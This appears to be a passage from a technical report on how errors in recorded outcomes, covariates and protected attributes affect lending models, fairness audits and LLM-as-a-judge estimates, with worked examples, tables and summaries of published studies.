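| Variable with known errors | Records needed, relative to perfect data |
|---|---|
| Outcome: 15% wrong in each direction, half are true 1s | 2.0 times |
| Outcome: 15% wrong in each direction, 5% are true 1s | 6.5 times |
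| Outcome: 30% of true 1s missed, 5% are true 1s | 1.5 times |
| Income: noise makes up a fifth of the recorded variance | 1.25 times |
| Group labels: 10% wrong, groups of equal size | 1.6 times |
| Group labels: 10% wrong, a tenth of people in group 1 | 2.6 times |

J is 0.7 in each of the first three rows, yet the penalties range from 1.5 to 6.5. When true 1s are rare and 15% of each class is recorded wrongly, most recorded 1s are false. If the only errors are true 1s recorded as 0s, every recorded 1 is correct, and the lender just has fewer of them.

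A similar penalty applies to training a classifier. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short proof for the case where a share η of outcomes are flipped at random. By the same reasoning as in the misclassification equation, a classifier with a true error rate of R disagrees with the records at a rate of

(1 − η)·R + η·(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)·R.

With η = 15%, classifiers that are truly wrong 10% and 15% of the time disagree with the records 22% and 25.5% of the time. The better classifier still looks better, but by 3.5 percentage points instead of 5, so telling them apart takes about twice as many records (1/0.7² ≈ 2) as it would if the records had no errors.

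Diochnos also presents Angluin and Laird's guarantee for choosing among a finite number of rules when one of them is perfect. To choose from 1,000 scorecards and be 95% sure of a true error rate below 5%, a lender needs about 17,300 records with 15% noise, compared with about 8,500 without noise. The lender needs to know only an upper limit on the noise rate η, which it can estimate from how often the best rule disagrees with the recorded labels. If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, it disagrees with 22% of the labels, which is still a valid upper limit on η but well above the true 15%.

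### Randomized response

When a survey adds errors to answers to protect privacy, the analyst knows the error rates, so the correction only requires more observations. In 1965 Warner proposed this method, called randomized response, for questions that people might not answer honestly. For example, each respondent privately uses a spinner, answering truthfully with a probability of 75% and giving the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" then reveals little about any one person, but the analyst knows that a0 and a1 are both 25% and J is 0.5. If 35% say yes to a question about tax evasion, the true rate is (0.35 − 0.25)/0.5 = 20%.

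This correction needs no validation sample or anchor points, as long as people follow the spinner. But with 1,000 respondents, the standard error is 3.0 points instead of the 1.3 points that truthful answers would give. Matching that precision would take 5.7 times as many people.

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds*, prove that no other way of protecting the answers can do much better than Warner's method. They measure privacy by a number α, where no answer may be more than e^α times as likely under one truth as under another. In the tax survey this ratio is 75/25 = 3, so α is 1.1. For small α, the effective sample size falls in proportion to α² whatever the method, and Warner's method achieves this rate. Because J is about α/2 when α is small, this is the same 1/J² penalty. With α = 0.25, people tell the truth 56% of the time, and a survey on an evenly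 split question needs about 65 times as many respondents.

### Why no method avoids a penalty

In *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) show that no algorithm can learn from noisy outcomes as efficiently as from clean ones. If no method can reduce the error below C/√n with n clean records, where C is a constant, then none can reduce it below C/√(J·n) with n noisy records. A method therefore needs at least 1/J times as many noisy records to reach the same bound.

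The reason is easiest to see for symmetric errors. Flipping 15% of outcomes has the same effect as replacing a random 30% of them with coin tosses, because half of the tosses will be right. If the lender had a list of the replaced records, it could discard them and learn from the remaining 70%. A lender without the list can't do better than one that has it, so it needs at least 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as many records as it would with clean data. If the two error rates differ, the same argument works with a weighted coin, and the share of replaced records is always 1 − J. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) splits up the errors this way in its proof.

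Their guarantee for the unbiased loss leaves a gap because it requires about 1/J² times as many records in the worst case. They do not know whether a better method or a better proof would close it. The answer depends on the problem. When the only errors are missed 1s and true 1s are rare, the penalty is close to 1/J, as in the third row of the table. But for random flips, *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that a penalty of 1/(1 − 2η)², which equals 1/J², is unavoidable when a perfect classifier exists, even for a learner that uses quantum data.

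The two bounds can lead to different decisions about which data to buy. Suppose a verified record costs $10 and an unverified one with J = 0.7 costs $6. Van Rooyen and Williamson's lower bound favors the data with the most J per dollar, here the unverified records (0.117 compared with 0.1). Their worst-case guarantee favors the data with the most J² per dollar, here the verified records (0.1 compared with 0.082). Both rules favor unverified records if unverified records cost less than $4.90 each, and verified records if unverified ones cost more than $7.

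### The extra cost of unknown error rates

When the error rates are known, all these corrections multiply the amount of data needed by a constant. Reeve and Kabán show that estimating the rates from the noisy data can require a much larger sample, because the multiple may grow with the precision required. Like the anchor-point method, their classifier uses the highest and lowest recorded probabilities to estimate a1 and a0. They assume that the true probability gets ever closer to 0 and 1 among increasingly unusual people, but nobody's outcome has to be certain.

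How fast errors fall as the sample grows depends on how quickly the true probability approaches 0 or 1 compared with how quickly people become scarce. In one of their examples, a single covariate x has a density that falls off as e^(−|x|), and the true probability is 1/(1 + e^(−τx)). If τ is at least 1, applicants with near-certain outcomes are common enough that the classifier's excess error (its error above that of the best possible rule) shrinks as fast as with clean data, apart from logarithmic factors. For problems of this kind, the worst-case rate is 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so halving the excess error takes four times as much data. If τ is 0.25, the rate is only n^(−2/7), and halving the excess error takes about 11 times as much data.

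No algorithm can avoid this slower rate without further assumptions. Reeve and Kabán prove this by constructing two populations with almost identical recorded outcomes, where many people's true probabilities are above 50% in one population and below 50% in the other. A lender that can't tell which population it faces will make the wrong decision about many of these people in at least one of the two. A logit model would avoid the problem only by assuming the shape of the curve.

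### Combining a small clean sample with a large noisy one

A lender with 10,000 unverified outcomes and the budget to audit 200 more could use the audit to estimate a0 and a1 and then correct the large sample. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance, which in the notation used here is

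[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·a0(1 − a0)/m0 + θ²·a1(1 − a1)/m1] / J²,

where m0 and m1 are the numbers of true 0s and true 1s in the audit. A larger n shrinks only the first term. The other two terms show how to divide the audit. If 10% of people are true 1s, a0 is 2% and a1 is 30%, the best split is about 2.7 true 0s for each true 1, whereas a random sample would contain nine. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labeling a small pilot sample first to get rough error rates. This design is harder to use for a lender, which doesn't know who is a true 0 before the audit.

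Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the audit differently. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which for recorded outcomes is

λ × (average of Y′ in the unaudited records) + average of (Y − λY′) in the audited records.

If the audit is a random sample, the two terms in Y′ cancel on average and leave the true rate. This holds for any fixed λ, even if the errors depend on income or race. The analyst chooses λ to reduce the variance. When the records are poor, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the audit, so the analyst does not have to divide by a small J.

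Here are the standard errors for the lender's overall repayment rate when half of applicants repay and J is 0.7:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 audited records alone | 3.5 points |
| 10,000 noisy records, error rates estimated from the audit | 3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 noisy records, error rates known | 0.7 points |

In this example, correcting with error rates estimated from the audit is slightly worse than ignoring the noisy records. With a very large noisy sample, the variance of this correction is 1/ρ² times that of prediction-powered inference, or about double here. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found prediction-powered inference more efficient.

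*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the effective sample size, the number of audited records that would give the same precision on their own. Here it is 385, so the 10,000 noisy records add as much precision as 185 audited ones. An unlimited number of noisy records would raise the effective sample size only to 392. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that analysts who plan a study as if predicted labels were true will collect too little data.

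Prediction-powered inference requires the audited records to resemble the rest. Suppose the audit covers older loans, of which 70% were repaid, while the true repayment rate for current loans is 50%. If the error rates are the same for both groups, the Rogan–Gladen estimator correctly gives 50%, but the prediction-powered estimate is 61%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator for this reason. Auditors who choose records as they go, or stop once a result looks clear, need other methods. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes that ordinary confidence intervals generally lose their stated coverage when the data determine when to stop.

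### Borrowed error rates and labels from language models

A comparison between groups is more precise if they can share one pair of error rates. Suppose the lender's 10,000 noisy records and 200 audited ones are split equally between two groups with true repayment rates of 60% and 40%. If the lender uses prediction-powered inference in each group separately, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap has a margin of about 10 points on either side. If the lender pools the audit to estimate one pair of error rates, the margin falls to 4 points.

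The narrower interval is misleading if the error rates differ between groups. Suppose a0 is 20% and a1 is 10% in group 1, and the two are swapped in group 0. The recorded rates are then 62% in group 1 and 38% in group 0. The pooled audit estimates error rates of 14% in each direction, which gives a corrected gap of 33 points. Its interval runs from about 28 to 39 and excludes the true gap of 20 points.

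Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in labels produced by language models. Developers often use one model as a "judge" to mark another's answers right or wrong, which means recording a yes-or-no outcome with error. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the standard MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table gives the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge, including those from PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference that chooses λ to reduce the variance.

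| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |
| PPI++ with twice as many human labels | 14.2 points | 9.0 to 19.5 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the estimate much worse than leaving it uncorrected. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so its labels for Gemma were almost uninformative. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right, though both intervals lay above the true value. An unlucky draw of questions for human labeling might explain this, since the method is unbiased only on average over such draws.

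Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before using the same error rates for all of them, but this check can miss serious problems. On mathematics questions, the judge's J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero. Yet the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0, when the models were almost equally accurate. J can even be identical when the error rates differ, as in the example with the false 33-point gap, where it is 0.7 for both groups of borrowers. An auditor should therefore compare the groups on a0 and a1 separately.

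## Does error in covariates and protected attributes do more harm than error in outcomes?

Errors in covariates and protected attributes can do more harm than errors in outcomes if the outcome errors are random. The claim fails when outcome errors depend on group membership. "Harm" here can mean less accurate decisions, a wrong measurement of the disparity between groups, a larger true disparity, or an error that is difficult to correct.

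Errors in covariates and errors in protected attributes do different kinds of harm, because lenders and auditors use the two differently. A lender bases its decisions on covariates, so errors in them make its decisions worse. These errors can't distort an audit of approval rates or true positive rates, which uses only decisions, outcomes and protected attributes. Errors in protected attributes can distort the audit, but they don't change the decisions of a lender that trains its model without those attributes.

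### The argument from econometrics

Few authors state the whole claim outright. The closest result is for straight-line regression, where random error in a covariate biases the slope, while random error in the outcome only makes it less precise. Hausman also explains that the data give only a range for the true slope. In a large sample, it lies between the estimated slope and that estimate divided by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression explains. R² is often about 0.3 in data on different people at one point in time. A lender that estimates $40 of extra repayment per $1,000 of income would then know only that the true figure is between $40 and $133. Random error in the outcome widens this range by lowering R², but it adds no bias.

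If repayment is recorded as yes or no, both kinds of error cause bias, so the econometric argument has to depend on which error is easier to correct. In a probit or logit, the analyst can estimate the outcome error rates, a0 and a1, from the same records as the coefficients, as long as they sum to less than one. Covariate errors are harder to correct in these nonlinear models. Hausman notes that the usual instrumental-variables estimate no longer converges to the true value, because the noise doesn't simply add to the residual. The alternatives he describes use a second measurement or an instrument and need stronger independence assumptions than a linear model does. The advantage for outcomes is real but smaller than it seems, since the outcome correction depends on the assumed functional form and on constant error rates.

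Machine-learning researchers have more often argued that errors in outcomes are worse. Prost and colleagues give limits on audit errors that cover both noisy covariates and noisy outcomes, but they consider noise in group labels not directly comparable to either.

### What random errors cost a lender

Suppose half of all applicants have a steady job. Of these, 90% repay, compared with 30% of the rest. The lender earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $4,000 on a default, so its cutoff is an 80% chance of repayment and it should approve only people with steady jobs. It then makes an average of $500 per loan, or $250 per applicant.

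The table shows the effect of random errors in some of the records. The lender has plenty of training data, and errors in the job records affect new applications as well as old ones.

| Error in the records | Profit per applicant, no correction | Profit per applicant, error rates known |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250 | $250 |
| 10% of outcomes | $250 | $250 |
| 10% of job records | $100 | $100 |
| 15% of outcomes | $0 | $250 |
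| 15% of job records | $25 | $25 |

With 10% of outcomes recorded wrongly, 82% of applicants with steady jobs have a recorded repayment, which is still above the cutoff, so the lender makes the right decisions. With 15% wrong, the figure falls to 78% and the lender refuses everyone. The lender can undo the damage by lowering its cutoff to 71%.

Covariate errors, such as those in the job records, recur with new applicants, while outcome errors stay in the training data. When 10% of the job records are wrong, only 84% of the applicants with a recorded steady job repay, and the lender can't use the error rate to work out which of them are really unemployed. To recover the lost $150, the lender needs better records, for example from calling employers.

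This supports the claim with respect to both accuracy and ease of correction. But the claim needs a condition, because at an error rate of 15%, a lender that corrects nothing loses more from the outcome errors.

### When one group is small

The best argument that errors in group labels do more harm than errors in outcomes comes from the size of the groups. In the earlier example with 100 minority applicants out of 1,000 and 10% of each group mislabeled, half of the recorded minority belonged to the majority. If 40% of the minority and 60% of the majority repay, these errors shrink the 20-point gap to 9.8 points. Mislabeling 10% of each outcome instead leaves a gap of 16 points, whatever the size of the groups.

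The contamination formula gives the results for other group sizes.

| Minority's share of applicants | Share of the recorded minority who belong to the majority | Recorded gap, 10% of group labels wrong | Recorded gap, 10% of outcomes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 16.0 points | 16 points |
| 25% | 25% | 14.3 points | 16 points |
| 10% | 50% | 9.8 points | 16 points |
| 5% | 68% | 6.3 points | 16 points |
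| 2% | 84% | 3.1 points | 16 points |

Almost all of this damage comes from mislabeled members of the majority. If the records mislabel 10 of the 100 minority applicants but only 10 of the 900 majority applicants, the recorded gap is 17.8 points, and outcome errors do more harm. In this example, label errors do more damage than getting 10% of outcomes wrong only if the records mislabel more than about 2.3% of the majority. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the records place majority members in the minority, which a single overall error rate does not show.

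Outcomes are similarly vulnerable to error when they are rare. Suppose that 4% of the minority and 2% of the majority default, a ratio of 2 and a difference of 2 percentage points. If 10% of outcomes are wrong, the recorded default rates are 13.2% and 11.6%, which reduces the ratio to 1.14 and the difference to 1.6 points. If instead 10% of group labels are wrong and the minority makes up 10% of the population, the recorded rates are 3.0% and 2.0%, which reduces the ratio to 1.48 and the difference to 1.0 point. Outcome errors do more harm to the ratio here and label errors do more harm to the difference, so the ranking can depend on which measure the auditor uses.

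### Outcomes are the yardstick

The main argument against the claim that error in covariates and protected attributes does more harm is that analysts use recorded outcomes to check everything else. They can use accurate outcomes to detect a biased covariate, but the data may contain no sign of a problem when the outcomes themselves are biased.

Suppose that past drug dealing predicts future dealing, and that police make one arrest per 20 sales by Black defendants but one per 40 sales by White defendants. A Black defendant with four past arrests and a White defendant with two have then each made about 80 sales. If a court knew who went on to deal again, it could fit a model that included race. The model would count each of the Black defendant's arrests half as much as each of the White defendant's, so the two would get the same score.

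But courts usually measure reoffending by new arrests, and here police detect new sales at the same unequal rates. The Black defendant is then about twice as likely to be rearrested, as one would expect from twice as many past arrests. Past arrests predict new ones equally well in both groups, so the score appears well calibrated. Nothing in the records shows that Black defendants receive twice the predicted risk of White defendants who behaved the same way. The error in the covariate would be easy to correct if the outcome were accurate.

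Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) describe in *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* how evaluating a model against the same flawed outcome masks fairness violations. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias in hospital software only because they had a second measure of illness. Fogliato and colleagues had no second measure of crime, so they could only calculate how much hidden offending would overturn an audit. Khani and Liang showed that random covariate noise also creates true disparities. But an analyst with correct outcomes and group labels can at least measure those disparities.

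Liao and Naghizadeh compare the two kinds of error, and in their theory covariate errors can cause more fairness criteria to fail. Demographic parity still holds under the outcome errors they study, but systematic errors in the disadvantaged group's covariates can cause violations of demographic parity, equal true positive rates, and equal false positive rates. In a simulation modeled on credit scores, they lowered the average score of creditworthy applicants in the disadvantaged group's training data and left the other scores unchanged. Equal false positive rates still held, but demographic parity and equal true positive rates did not.

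This result depends on a change in measurement between training and use. Suppose creditworthy applicants in both groups have scores with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, but the training data record the disadvantaged group's scores 5 points too low. A lender that wants to approve 84% of creditworthy applicants in each group sets cutoffs of 50 for the advantaged group and 45 for the disadvantaged group. Liao and Naghizadeh apply such cutoffs to correctly measured applicants, which in this example means approving 93% of creditworthy applicants in the disadvantaged group. If new scores were also 5 points too low, the lender would approve 84% in both groups and meet the criterion. Covariate errors that stay the same between training and use therefore don't violate these criteria, but switching to a better data source without retraining may violate them.

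### Older experiments on accuracy

Frénay and Verleysen's (2014) survey, *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, cites experiments in which errors in outcomes were potentially more harmful to classifiers than errors in covariates. The two reasons it gives are that a dataset has many covariates but only one outcome, and that some covariates matter little for learning, whereas the outcome always matters. The survey also cites an exception for decision trees, where covariate errors can do more harm if they affect many covariates.

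Gupta and Gupta (2019), in *Dealing with Noise Problem in Machine Learning Data-sets*, reviewed 79 studies and also concluded that covariate noise is usually less harmful than outcome noise. This is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because the conclusion is one sentence in the discussion and the review doesn't pool any results to support it. More than three-quarters of the studies concern outcome noise, and most of the review covers how to find and remove errors rather than how much harm they do. Gupta and Gupta also note that very few methods can detect records with covariate errors, which counts in favor of the claim about ease of correction.

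These findings seem to conflict with the lender example, in which random errors in 10% of outcomes do no harm. Sample size partly explains the difference. Suppose two classes are easy to separate, but 10% of the training outcomes are wrong. A classifier that copies the outcome of the most similar past case will be wrong 10% of the time. With a majority vote of the three most similar cases, it will be wrong 2.8% of the time, and with five, 0.9%. Averaging over more cases removes the harm, but a flexible method with few records doesn't have many similar cases to average over.

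The effect of outcome errors also depends on the model. Frénay and Verleysen describe Lachenbruch's result that, for two classes with normally distributed covariates and equal spreads, outcome errors do not affect a linear rule in large samples if both classes have the same error rate. If the spreads differ and the analyst uses a quadratic rule, even equal error rates affect the predictions. The quadratic rule fits a normal distribution to each recorded class, but a class that contains wrong records is a mixture of two distributions.

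Experiments that add the same percentage of errors to each variable also ignore how common those errors are in practice. Yang, Wu and Zhu (2004) argue that covariate errors happen more often than outcome errors but get less attention. If 5% of the entries in each of 20 covariates are wrong, independently of each other, 64% of records contain at least one wrong covariate, while the same error rate in the outcome affects only 5% of records. Covariate errors could therefore do more total harm even if each one does less harm than an outcome error.

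### A direct comparison from 2026

Most experiments add errors either to outcomes or to protected attributes. Vargas and Delgadillo (2026), in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*, added them to each separately and to both together. They used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Outcome | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD (online courses) | 31,482 | Student passes | Gender |
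| Adult (US census) | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Rearrest within two years | Race |
| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Sex |

In each dataset they flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the outcomes, of the protected attribute, or of both, choosing the records at random. They then trained a random forest, a support vector machine and a logistic regression on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%, repeating every test ten times. None of the classifiers had a fairness constraint. They measured accuracy and a fairness score,

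½ × |difference in false positive rates| + ½ × |difference in true positive rates|,

where zero means equalized odds. The absolute values prevent the two differences from canceling, as they could in the score that Ghosh and colleagues used.

At first glance, errors in outcomes seem to do more harm than errors in the protected attribute. Accuracy fell as the share of flipped outcomes rose in every dataset except COMPAS, where the decline was inconsistent. Flipping only the protected attribute barely changed accuracy. The fairness score was mostly stable when outcomes were flipped and tended to fall slightly when the protected attribute was flipped, except in the German data, where it stayed stable throughout. Flipping both gave results similar to flipping outcomes alone.

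Vargas and Delgadillo's design doesn't support that conclusion, because they added the errors before splitting the data and so also tested the classifiers on wrong outcomes and wrong group labels. Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, avoid this problem by running separate experiments with errors in only the training data, only the test data, and both. Only the first kind shows how much worse the errors make the classifier itself.

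This example shows how much the test data matter, using one fixed classifier and two groups of equal size in which half of the people are true 1s. The classifier has true and false positive rates of 95% and 25% in one group, and 75% and 5% in the other. Its true accuracy is 85% and its true fairness score is 20 points. The table shows what a tester would measure if outcomes or group labels were flipped in the test data only.

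| Share flipped | Accuracy, outcomes flipped | Accuracy, group labels flipped | Fairness score, outcomes flipped | Fairness score, group labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 10% | 78% | 85% | 20 points | 16 points |
| 20% | 71% | 85% | 20 points | 12 points |
| 30% | 64% | 85% | 20 points | 8 points |
| 40% | 57% | 85% | 20 points | 4 points |

The table shows the same main pattern as the experiment, even though this classifier never changes. Measured accuracy falls only when outcomes are flipped, and measured unfairness falls only when group labels are flipped. Wrong outcomes mix each group's true positive rate with its false positive rate. Both rates are 20 points higher for the first group here, so mixing them leaves the differences unchanged, and the unfairness score in the fourth column stays at 20 points.

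Wrong test outcomes can also raise the score if the groups have different shares of true 1s. In the earlier example, with repayment rates of 60% and 40%, the perfect classifier's score would rise from zero to 7.4 points when 10% of outcomes are flipped and to 19.2 points when 40% are. A stable score in a real dataset could therefore result from several effects that happen to cancel.

Vargas and Delgadillo warn that their score may be insensitive to noise, or that randomness may hide the differences between groups, so that the score indicates fairness where none exists. For flipped group labels, the table supports the second explanation. The same caution should apply to their conclusion about accuracy, since flipping 40% of the test outcomes would cut a measured accuracy of 85% to 57% even if training had gone perfectly.

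Two of their results remain hard to explain. In COMPAS, flipping 40% of the test outcomes should by itself reduce a measured accuracy of 67% to 53%, and chance is unlikely to hide a drop that large in over 1,200 test cases. When both outcomes and group labels are flipped, the fairness score should shrink as it does when only group labels are flipped, but it resembles the score for flipped outcomes.

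Chance may explain part of the second puzzle in the smallest dataset. The German test set has only 200 people, and because the score uses absolute values, random differences between the groups tend to raise it. If a third of these people were women, a perfectly fair classifier that approved 90% of good risks and half of bad ones would still score about 8 points on average. A true disparity below that level could disappear without changing the score much.

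### When each side is right

The table sets out when errors in covariates or group labels do more harm than errors in outcomes.

| Type of harm | Covariate errors do more harm if | Group-label errors do more harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate decisions | Outcome errors are random, and the lender has plenty of data and the right cutoff | The classifier uses the labels, and they predict the outcome well |
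| Wrong measure of disparity | The audit compares people with similar covariates | The audit compares approval rates, or the records place many majority members in a small minority |
| Larger true disparity | Outcome errors are equally common in both groups | The lender uses the labels to enforce a fairness constraint |
| Difficult correction | The lender can't get better records for new applicants | The labels come from names and addresses, and nobody has checked them |

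These conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. For example, a small covariate error can still do less harm than a large outcome error, even if both are random.

Outcome errors do more harm when they depend on group membership and no better measure of the outcome exists. Random outcome errors can also do more harm if the outcome is rare, the model is too flexible for the amount of data, or the lender uses an uncorrected cutoff far from 50%. In the arrest example, improving the covariates or the race labels would not have revealed the problem. For a loan, by contrast, a missed payment is the event the lender wants to predict, and payment records are usually more reliable than an applicant's stated income or a race inferred from a surname. The claim that errors in covariates and protected attributes do more harm is therefore more plausible for lending than for criminal justice or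 health care.
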